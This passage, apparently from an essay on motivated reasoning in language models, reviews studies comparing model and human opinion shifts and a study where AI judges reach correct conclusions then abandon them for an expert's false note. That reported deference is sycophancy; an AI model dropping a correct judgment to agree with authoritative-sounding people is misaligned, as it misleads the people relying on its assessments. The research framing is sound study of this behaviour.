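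To detect a directional goal in people, researchers change the goal and keep the information the same. In one of the studies that Pate and colleagues repeated, some people were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and others their opinion on an energy law. Those thinking about their party moved closer to its position. When models received the same instructions, their changes in opinion correlated at best moderately with people's. The correlation was 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.42 for one Mistral model, and it wasn't significant for the other models. This gives little reason to think that the instructions produced human-like motives in models.

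Brown and colleagues describe their judges' reversals as "motivated deference". Their results show that a judge can reach the right conclusion and then abandon it for an expert's, but a judge without a motive would do the same if it gave too much weight to experts' statements. Training could also have rewarded models for agreeing with people who sound authoritative. That would be somewhat more like a motive, because the model would have learned to agree for the sake of agreement. Researchers could test this by comparing copies of one model before and after such training, using the same work, evidence and false note.
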